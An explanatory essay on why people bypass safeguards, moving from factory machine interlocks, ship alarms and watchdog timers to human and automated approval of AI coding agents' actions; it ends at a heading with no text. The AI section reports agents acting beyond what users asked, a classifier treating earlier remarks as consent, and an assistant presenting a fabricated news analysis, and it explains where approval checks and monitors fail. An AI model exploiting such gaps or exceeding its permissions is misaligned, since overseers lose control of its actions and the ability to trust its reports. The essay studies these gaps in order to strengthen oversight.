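The reasons people give for bypassing safeguards may be partly excuses. Operators of machining centres, which cut metal under computer control, often complained that the guard blocked their view. The researchers doubted that opening the guard door would help much, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece anyway.

Operators also rated the danger much lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, averaging 2.53 against 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues suggest that each uneventful day at a bypassed machine makes the bypass seem safer. The specialists' ratings were judgements too, but there had been 27 accidents and 13 near accidents on the 202 machines, not all necessarily caused by the bypass.

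### Scoring one conveyor

DGUV's research institute, IFA, has developed a method for assessing the incentive to bypass a safeguard. The method is now available as a web application, and DGUV says companies can use it during design, before delivery or once a machine is in service.

*Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) presents a more detailed tool, developed in Quebec, that draws on the German method and the international standard for interlocks. The user lists each task and its operating mode, then considers whether bypassing occurs. The user then marks which of 72 possible incentives apply and whether each has a slight or a significant effect. The tool rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

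Five safety practitioners at four companies tried it on 18 machines. One was a discharge conveyor inside an enclosure, with an interlock key in the control panel. This table shows some of the incentives they marked, taken from *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*:

| | Clearing a jam | Preventive maintenance | Weekly cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Automatic or manual | Manual | Manual |
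| Safeguard slows the work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguard reduces visibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguard disturbs production | Yes | No | No |
| Bypassing is more convenient | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguard is easy to disable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers lack commitment to preventing bypassing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentives marked, out of 72 | 45 | 28 | 22 |
| Probability of bypassing | High | Moderate | Moderate |

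The enclosure was equally easy to disable for all three tasks, and the practitioners saw the same lack of commitment from managers in each. But disabling it brought a greater benefit when clearing a jam, because it got in the way while production was stopped. The company would therefore do best to start with jams, perhaps by making them rarer or adding a slow mode for clearing them.

The tool's rating depends on the number of incentives, how strong they are, and the earlier answer about whether bypassing occurs. An adjustment task on a coating machine had only two incentives but was rated significant, while a maintenance task on a press had 40 and was rated moderate. The practitioners were 82% satisfied with the tool, but this does not show that it predicts which guards people will bypass.

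### Remove the reason, then strengthen the lock

The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, treats foreseeable bypassing as a design problem. Its approach is to remove the reason for bypassing first, then make bypassing harder, and finally monitor the guard for signs of it. The current international edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), is the third. The British version, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), is based on it and includes a later European amendment.

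Removing the reason for bypassing a safeguard usually means providing a safe way to do the awkward jobs. In *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, a checklist for companies, Otto (2019) asks whether a machine has suitable modes for setting up, clearing faults and cleaning. The checklist requires anyone who has to set up a running machine with a guard open to disable automatic control and, where possible, reduce speed or power. They also need an enabling device, which permits movement only while they hold it. In effect, this replaces the interlock with a dead-man control. Workers could wedge it, like the pedals on the Tangara trains, but a slower machine would give them more time to get clear.

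If some incentive to bypass the interlock remains, designers can make it harder to do so. A coded switch responds only to its own matching part, and hidden or permanent fixings make both parts harder to reach or remove. Apfeld and colleagues found that manufacturers were reluctant to use such fixings because they complicate assembly and maintenance.

A simple interlock would accept a constant "door closed" signal indefinitely, but the machine's controller can also monitor whether the guard's signals make sense. For example, it can check that the door opens and closes at certain points in the work. If a worker has to open the door to unload every finished part, and the controller counts 50 parts while the door has apparently stayed shut, something is wrong with the signal.

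### Do harder locks just move the bypass?

Apfeld and colleagues expected that if a machine can run only with its safeguard bypassed, any measure that does not fix this will only change how people bypass it. Production has to continue, so workers who cannot fool a switch may remove the guard or alter something else. A human overseer who receives too many approval requests has a similar incentive to find a quicker way through them.

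The argument is strongest where workers have no safe way to do the job. Of 100 machines that people ran in automatic mode with a bypass, 60 had no safe arrangement for the manual work involved. For special modes such as setting up, the figure was 63 of 82. These figures are inconsistent with the report's overview, which puts the share without a safe arrangement at only 30 to 40%. Whichever figures are right, stronger locks alone would have left many workers unable to do their jobs, but might have pushed many others to use a safe alternative they already had.

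A British study gives some support for using stronger locks. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* summarises research on computer-controlled machine tools. Managers and operators regarded bypassing as normal and associated it with setting up, testing new programs, removing swarf and smoothing rough edges. Bypassing was common on "semi-CNC" machines, which are typically manual machines with added computer control or machines with limited computer functions.

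Procter reports in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* that semi-CNC and older machines tended to have interlocks that were easier to defeat. This suggests that difficulty deters some people. But semi-CNC machines may also do more one-off jobs with awkward workpieces, which make a standard guard a nuisance. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not apply across the industry. Procter runs a company that sells machine guards, though he also recommends asking operators what they need before designing one.

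The German evidence points more towards inconvenience. More than half of the 202 bypassed machines dated from 1995 or later, by which time European machinery rules were binding. Apfeld and colleagues suspected that manufacturers, unsure how to comply, had enclosed their machines in ways that made them harder to use. However, newer machines may also have had more interlocks to bypass, and the sample cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

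In the second survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 14.9% reported this for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV says this is because these devices get in the way less. They can also be harder to bypass by simple means, so this comparison does not establish the reason either.

None of these studies followed the same machines before and after they got a stronger lock, so the claim that bypasses move elsewhere is a sensible prediction with little direct testing. It is most convincing where the job cannot be done without a bypass. Making work easier does not always prevent bypassing. People bypassed safeguards on 40 machines in automatic mode even though a safe arrangement already existed, and the researchers found that operators often misused a special mode for watching the process with fewer safeguards.

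### When the boss knows

Many managers know about the bypasses. In the second survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of one, while only 16.9% could definitely rule this out. DGUV treated awareness as a sign of tolerance and compared the two groups:

| | Bypassing tolerated | Bypassing not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
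| Machines with a permanent bypass | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident rate | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The accident rate is apparently the share of respondents who knew of at least one accident caused by bypassing, so it does not mean that a worker's risk doubles. An accident can also reveal that a manager knew about a bypass, which would strengthen the link even if the manager's attitude had not caused the accident. Where guards badly obstruct the work, workers have more reason to bypass them and managers to ignore the bypassing.

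Company size probably does not explain the whole accident gap. Small firms were more tolerant than large ones, but large firms have more machines on which an accident could have happened at some point, so size alone might have made tolerant companies look safer.

Tolerance could plausibly also cause harm, because a manager who ignores a bypass removes the main penalty for it and may never tell the manufacturer that the guard is impractical. On the 202 machines in the first study, companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and 14% of respondents reported that the company expected operators to bypass safeguards. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown people how to bypass safeguards, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means.

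Otto, who wrote the second survey report, told EUROGIP that "superiors are the best protection" until every workplace has user-friendly devices that resist tampering. Superiors can provide that protection only if they want the safeguard on.

### Two kinds of silence at sea

A ship's captain has authority over the bridge watch alarm and may also be the person it is meant to check. Letting only the captain switch it off stops a tired junior officer from disabling it, but this could not help on Solong, where the captain himself was on watch.

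The alarm can also be a nuisance. An officer who waits for the light each time has to press the button 20 to 80 times in a four-hour watch, depending on the length of the quiet period. If ordinary use of the bridge equipment also resets the timer, the officer has to press the button far less often and has much less reason to switch the alarm off.

The crew asleep below hear nothing whether the alarm is disabled, an alert officer keeps resetting it, or a drowsy officer resets it out of habit. Investigators usually learn which it was only after a collision or grounding, so their records cannot show how many ships arrive safely with the alarm off.

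If the shipping company received a message whenever somebody switched off the alarm at sea, it could tell a disabled alarm from one that was being answered. The message would also reach somebody senior to the captain. But it would not reveal a drowsy officer who keeps pressing the button, and it would achieve little if the company tolerated sailing without the alarm.

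## How can failed software keep sending a healthy heartbeat?

A ship's bridge alarm stays quiet because somebody keeps pressing the button or has switched the alarm off. A computer can stop its own alarm from sounding after its main program has failed, even though nobody intended this.

The alarm in this case is a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer if its counter reaches zero before the program resets it. Koopman (2014), in *proper watchdog timer use*, compares this to asking a teenager on a date to call home every couple of hours.

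*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes how the Clementine spacecraft's mission was cut short in 1994 for lack of such a restart. Its processor had a watchdog, but the team did not use it, although the lead software designer objected. After two months of mapping the moon, the software apparently crashed and left one or more thrusters firing. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect, and by the time a hardware reset worked, there was almost no fuel left. The designers had included a time limit on thruster firing, but they had written it in software, so it failed too.

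### A reset from the wrong place

Using a watchdog doesn't help if the wrong part of the program resets it. Many small computers have a hardware timer that regularly interrupts the main program to run a short routine. A programmer who wants reliable resets may be tempted to put them there:

```
timer routine, every 10 milliseconds:
    reset the watchdog

main program:
    repeat forever:
        read the sensors
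        calculate the new motor setting    <- stuck here
        send the setting to the motor
```

If the calculation gets stuck, the timer routine still interrupts it 100 times a second and resets the watchdog each time. The watchdog therefore never restarts the computer, and the motor stays at its last setting. The horn sequencer at Hoxie had the same fault.

The simplest repair is to reset the watchdog from the main loop, after the work is done. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog*, a chip maker's guide, recommends this, and accepts a reset from an interrupt routine only if the routine first confirms that various parts of the program have run correctly. A program with several tasks needs a report from each of them:

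```
each task, after finishing its work:
    set its own flag

checking routine:
    if every flag is set:
        clear all the flags
        reset the watchdog
```

Checking only the least urgent task is simpler than checking them all, but it can miss the failure of a more urgent one. The least urgent task runs only when the others leave it time, and as Koopman points out, a dead urgent task leaves it more time, so its heartbeat continues. A long timeout also delays detection. If a task should run every 5 milliseconds and the watchdog waits 800, the task will be 795 milliseconds late before the watchdog acts.

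Koopman has alleged that Toyota made the timer-routine error in an electronic throttle. He was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. His paper *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) reports that a hardware timer routine reset the watchdog, which could detect the death of only one task. The watchdog would have missed the death of "Task X", which calculated the throttle angle and ran most of the software's failsafes.

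The evidence that the watchdog had a gap is stronger than the evidence that the gap caused any deaths. The jury blamed the throttle system and awarded $3 million, but Toyota disputed that the system was flawed. NASA had earlier investigated reports of Toyotas accelerating by themselves and found no "smoking gun", though it had limited time and information. Koopman had not seen the source code himself.

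The car also had a second processor. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), if Task X had died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this processor would force the throttle to idle after about 200 milliseconds. Koopman objects that a driver who was already braking when the fault began might have to release the pedal completely to trigger this response. Few drivers would think to do that while the car was speeding up.

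### Time windows and questions

Crashed software often keeps running instructions from elsewhere in its memory, so it can reset the watchdog by accident even when the reset instruction is in the right place. Ganssle saw crashed software keep running on a gauge that sent gamma rays through hot steel. When a hardware fault crashed the software, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the source. The crashed software then reopened the shutter while an engineering vice-president had his head in the beam's path.

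Some chips guard against accidental resets of the watchdog timer by requiring the program to write two different values to it. The usual two values are also often used to test memory, so a runaway memory test can write both and keep the watchdog from triggering.

A time window is a better defence. For example, the watchdog might accept a reset only between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the last one, and restart the computer if a reset comes too early or too late. Crashed software usually runs too fast or too slowly to send resets within the window. But the window can't detect a crash in the main software if a timer routine sends the resets, because they still arrive on time.

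Another repair is challenge and response, in which the watchdog sends a number and the program has to return the right answer in time. The number does not have to be secret, because the aim is to catch accidents, not forgery. However, if the timer routine can work out the answer alone, it can keep answering correctly while the main program is stuck. The designer therefore has to build the answer from values that the different tasks produce as they work. Even then, a correct answer proves only that the code producing those values ran.

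Ganssle suggests a version of this for simple chips. The program starts each round with a known number, adds a fixed amount at each of two points in its work, and resets the watchdog only if the totals are right. This method catches a skipped stage, but a crash could still make the program jump past the checks and land directly on the reset instruction.

### Three kinds of supervision in cars

Car software commonly runs dozens of tasks on one computer, so it needs a more systematic way to collect these reports. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023), part of a software standard developed by carmakers and their suppliers, provides one. Programmers place checkpoints in the code, and each checkpoint reports to a supervising program when the software reaches it. The supervisor can apply three kinds of rule to these reports.

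Suppose a task runs every 10 milliseconds. It reads the wheel speed, calculates a brake pressure and sends the result to the brakes. The limits in this table are invented:

| Supervision | Rule | Example of a fault it catches | Example of a fault it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | The task starts 9 to 11 times in 100 ms | The task stops, or restarts too often | The task starts but skips the calculation |
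| Deadline | The calculation takes 1 to 4 ms | The calculation hangs | The task never sends the result |
| Logical | Read, then calculate, then send | The task skips a step | The task stops, so no new checkpoint arrives to compare |

Together, the three rules cover most of each other's gaps, but none of them checks the data values. If the wheel-speed sensor freezes at 50 km/h, the task can still read that number, calculate with it and send the result, all on time and in the right order.

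The checkpoints also limit which failures the rules can catch. AUTOSAR gives the example of a component with a single checkpoint at the start of a repeating routine, so the supervisor can detect only that the routine started again and whether it did so on time. Checkpoints at every branch would reveal much more, but they make the configuration large and complicated, so engineers have more chances to make mistakes.

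The supervisor can also fail, so it gives a separate piece of software, the watchdog driver, permission to reset the hardware watchdog a limited number of times, and renews that permission while all is well. If the supervisor stops, the permission runs out and the hardware restarts the computer. The standard acknowledges that a faulty supervisor might keep renewing the permission, and suggests placing checkpoints inside the supervisor as well.

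### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

On a network, a monitor on a separate machine usually checks servers' heartbeats and replaces any server that stops sending them. In 2017 Huang and colleagues described a kind of failure that this arrangement misses, which they called gray failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises their definition as a partial failure in which a component appears healthy to some parts of a system and failed to others. A server might answer every network test and report a normal status while a faulty processor core or overloaded memory makes it too slow to be useful to the people relying on it.

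The code that sends the heartbeat is often separate from the service it reports on, so the service can fail while the heartbeats continue. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) shows the two as separate processes in its diagram of common storage failures. They can also be separate threads, which run side by side within one process.

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied how server software fails in this way. They sampled 20 failures from each of five widely used systems, including the Apache web server and the Cassandra database, using bug reports that developers had marked as critical and excluding complete crashes. In 48 of the 100 cases, some function was stuck while the process could still send its heartbeat on time. Another 17 involved severe slowness. The three most common causes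 were unexpected errors, operations that waited forever, and faulty error-handling code.

Most of these faults would have been hard to find by testing before release, because 71 of the 100 depended on particular conditions, inputs or faults in other processes. Finding the cause afterwards took a median of six days and five hours. In *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, Wu, Pan and Huang (2024) still found 20 new bugs of this kind in the latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

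### Checks that imitate the work

Lou and colleagues concluded that a check should do a small amount of the same work as the program, so that it runs into the same problems. Writing hundreds of these checks by hand would be slow and error-prone, so they built OmegaGen, a tool that generates them from the program's source code.

The tool first finds code that runs continuously, such as a loop that saves data, and picks out the operations in it that could fail in use, like writing to a disk, sending data over a network or waiting for a lock (a mechanism that lets only one part of a program use something at a time). It removes nearly everything else, leaving a short imitation of the original code. The imitation runs alongside the original in the same process, using copies of the data the program is currently handling. If the imitation reports an error or takes more than four seconds, the check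 fails. To avoid damaging real data, the imitation writes to a test file in the same directory.

The team reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. The generated checks caught 20 of them, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. The systems' built-in heartbeats caught none. The team also wrote four more advanced detectors for comparison, and the best of these caught 11. The checks also exposed a previously unknown fault in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps small shared records for other programs.

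These results are impressive, but the same team wrote the tool, chose the failures and built the competing detectors. Eight of the 20 catches relied on rules written for a particular system, so engineers who know their software less well might catch fewer. The checks also slowed the systems by 5.0 to 6.6%.

The checks raised no false alarms in 12 hours of normal running. When the team overloaded the systems or injected harmless temporary errors, up to 1.2% of check runs raised a false alarm. Confirming each alarm before reporting it cut the highest rate to 0.07%. At that rate, a check that runs every second would still raise about 60 false alarms in a day of such conditions. That is tolerable if each alarm only adds a line to a log, but not if each one restarts a server.

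### A storage server whose writes hang

One of the reproduced failures had occurred in a working ZooKeeper system. A network problem blocked the leading server while it was sending out a copy of its data and holding a lock that writes needed. Lou and colleagues describe the engineer on call as puzzled because writes had been timing out for more than ten minutes, yet reads worked and the server answered the monitoring query "RUOK" with "IMOK".

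A hypothetical storage server with the same fault normally handles 200 writes a second, while a separate thread sends a heartbeat every second. Then every write hangs. The operators could rely on the heartbeat, on a test write every ten seconds with a four-second timeout, or on reports from users' software, which gives up on a write after 30 seconds.

| | Heartbeat | Test write | Reports from users |
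|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of the hang | None | After 4 to 14 seconds | After about 30 seconds, if anyone is writing |
| Extra work for the server | One tiny message a second | 0.05% more writes | Almost none |
| Likely cause of a false stop | Lost messages | A disk that is briefly very busy | A fault in the user's own connection |

The test write looks like the best choice, though it adds 8,640 small writes a day. If one in 10,000 of them timed out on a healthy server, it would cause a false alarm nearly every day. Waiting for two failures in a row would increase detection time to between 14 and 24 seconds. It would also reduce false alarms to about one in 32 years if timeouts were independent, but the improvement would be much smaller in practice because a busy disk tends to stay busy for a while.

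A test write also has to follow the same path as a real one. If it goes to another disk, or doesn't need the lock that is stuck, it will succeed while every customer's write fails. Lou and colleagues tried a detector that sent artificial requests to parts of the program. It missed the reproduced ZooKeeper failure, which the imitation check caught in 4.3 seconds. Their own checks can miss failures in a similar way, because a storage system that spreads files across machines may put the test file on a healthy machine.

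A detector based on users' responses also missed the reproduced ZooKeeper failure, even though users know whether their own writes worked and timeouts had alerted people to the original failure. It missed 15 of the 22 failures in total, many of them in internal functions whose effects took time to reach users. In one case it flagged a healthy process as faulty. Operators can reduce the risk of such errors by waiting until several unconnected users report the same server, but this again takes longer.

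| Detector | Failures caught, out of 22 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in heartbeat | 0 | Not measured |
| Artificial requests | 3 | 0.2 to 3.2% |
| Users' responses | 7 | Not measured |
| Imitation of real work | 20 | 5.0 to 6.6% |

The heartbeat is still worth keeping because it catches a complete crash quickly and uses almost no resources. It also helps with diagnosis, because a server with a steady heartbeat and failing writes probably has a gray failure, so an engineer can look for a stuck function straight away. Restarting the server does not always fix the problem. In the ZooKeeper outage, engineers restarted the leading process and the symptom soon came back.

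### Wrong answers, delivered on time

A server can also complete every write promptly and store the wrong data. In the 2020 study, 15 of the 100 failures were silent in this way, losing or corrupting data or producing wrong results. Checks that look for errors and delays generally miss such failures, and detecting them requires some knowledge of what the correct result should be.

Programmers often specify part of what software should do in the tests they run before release. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to turn those tests into checks that run while the system is in use. A test might store one particular record and confirm that it can be read back, and the derived check would apply the same rule to whatever records customers store. The checks caught 15 of 20 silent failures that the researchers reproduced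 in four large systems, but they can enforce only what somebody thought to test.

Software built on language models can also turn an internal error into a fluent report, which makes the failure harder to detect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant made of about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks showed nothing wrong, and people reading the output eventually caught about 70% of them. Wu counted only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so the study doesn't show how often such checks work. He also runs the system and classified the failures with help from an AI model but no independent reviewer.

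Wu found that 67 of the checks had run no instructions for months and had presumably passed every time. He now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check fails when it should.

In one of the incidents, a fault saved a web error page where the assistant expected news. The language model then wrote an industry analysis about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Because the job had run and the message had arrived, only a reader who doubted the story had any reason to check it.

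## What does a human overseer's approval of an AI system's action prove?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop before a risky step and show a person the proposed action to approve or reject. Clicking "approve" shows that somebody responded, like pressing the button on a ship's bridge, but the agent then goes ahead whether or not that person read what they approved.

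Coding agents usually work inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what they can reach. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, determines where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. Codex has to ask before it goes beyond these limits. The user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session, including ones Codex hasn't requested yet.

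Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that 105 involved user review. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code setup.py contains.

### How often people approve

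Users of Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look harder at plans than at single actions, though they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

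Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These users save time by removing the interruption, much as factory workers do when they remove an awkward machine guard.

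OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 went outside the sandbox, and each of those would have stopped work until somebody answered. The researchers worried that users would approve commands they didn't understand or switch to a mode with no limits.

Both companies responded by letting software answer most of the prompts. OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, passes each request to a separate agent. In the snapshot it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and asked the user about the other three. Anthropic's auto mode, launched in March 2026, uses a classifier that allows or blocks actions. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans. If the classifier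 blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Careless approval or harmless requests?

An approval rate of 97% may mean only that at least 97% of the requests were fine. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved 99% of requests, yet it denied 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Suppose two overseers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each rejects 30. The first rejects nine harmful requests and 21 harmless ones, while the second rejects one harmful request and 29 harmless ones. Both have a 97% approval rate, but the first approved one harmful request and the second approved nine.

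To tell the overseers apart, somebody has to find out which requests were harmful. An expert could re-examine a random sample of approved actions, but 100 approvals from the worse overseer would contain only about one harmful action on average. Response times are easier to collect. Nobody can read a 50-line script in half a second, although a slow answer may only mean that the overseer was away from the screen. It also helps to compare approval rates for risky and routine actions, and for the start and end of a long session.

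Surveys can reveal habits that can't be seen in approval rates. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents. These findings are self-reported, and only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of agents' actions that could have confirmed their answers.

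The most direct way to test an overseer is to plant a request they should reject. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

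The classifier also blocked all but six of the 143 commands that the testers caught, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

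The 13.6% figure probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour a mode that lets its agent run longer. Still, if testers like these approved nearly every harmless command, and 1% of all commands were dangerous, their approval would lower the chance that a command was dangerous only from 1% to about 0.87%.

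The classifier, too, approves some actions it should block. In an earlier test, it missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

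### Would fewer prompts help?

If overseers tire, asking them to review every action may be less safe than asking them to review a few important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a reviewer who receives five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth. The second reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful request, even though more of the system's actions are reviewed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain cases.

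*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment, 113 participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

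The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under the rules, participants had explicitly approved 133. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust anyone, so fatigue can't fully explain these approvals. Some participants may not have noticed, or minded, that an action went beyond the original request.

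Software that learns from approvals could make these mistakes permanent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

Some users stop judging each action and watch the agent's work instead. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code, experienced users use automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Their oversight depends on noticing a rare fault without being prompted to check.

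### Why people miss rare faults

For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed about four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of scans contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Other researchers have found the same pattern many times, including with radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this work, reports that miss rates typically rise from about 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets become rare. The effect can be even larger for the rarest items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items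 that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People who rarely see a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one. In some tasks they also press the "nothing here" button too soon out of habit. Making people wait before they answer has not reliably solved the problem, so a mandatory pause before overseers can press "approve" may not help much.

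The results may not transfer fully to approval prompts, because an overseer judges one described action, whereas a baggage screener searches a cluttered picture. The effect of rarity also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more reluctant to report road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare category. Overseers of AI agents get a kind of feedback, because most approved actions visibly turn out fine, so they may become less inclined to object.

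Automation can also weaken human oversight through automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over other evidence, and automation complacency, a failure to monitor the system closely enough. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its overseer less likely to catch the failures that remain.

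### The test car in Tempe

The crash behind that report happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The supervisor in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the automation, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency. If she did nothing, the car kept driving, so it received the same signal from an attentive supervisor who saw no problem as from one who was looking at her phone.

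The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the supervisor to act. The supervisor was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

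Uber had a camera pointing at the supervisor but seldom used the recordings. The recordings showed that she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Managers usually checked recordings only after somebody reported a possible violation. They had caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rule in less than a year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's recordings. The tablet required no input from her during the last 19 minutes, so the car had no working liveness check on her.

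Uber had also removed two other protections. Until about five months before the crash, a second person sat in the passenger seat to record events. Uber decided that the tablet made this job simple enough for the supervisor to do alone, which let it put more cars on the road. It also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

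Volvo's braking was a limit that worked independently of the supervisor. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre staged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

The NTSB found that the supervisor's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency were among the contributing factors. The supervisor deliberately broke the rules by watching television, so the crash was not purely a case of fading attention. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sent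 an immediate alert to the car and a report to the manager who reviewed the recordings.

### Planting false threats

A planted error tests whether an overseer notices problems, which a camera tracking where they look cannot show. Airports run this kind of test with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

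This is a form of challenge and response, since the screener has to recognise the threat and the usual answer is wrong. An AI agent's overseer could be tested in a similar way. A planted request would describe a harmful action, and the software would discard the request whatever the overseer clicked.

Planted threats may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for the letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% of the screens. In one condition, half the students also saw 50 planted screens among the 250 real ones, which raised the share of screens with a T to 25%. Each planted screen had a T and was followed by feedback. These students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

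In a further experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted screens. An overseer who often sees planted file deletions might therefore get better at spotting deletions but not leaks of private data. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common rather than from feedback alone. Planted tests also can't replace every other check. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding them did not lead to more cancers being found than having two people examine each scan.

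### What 59 catches in a row support

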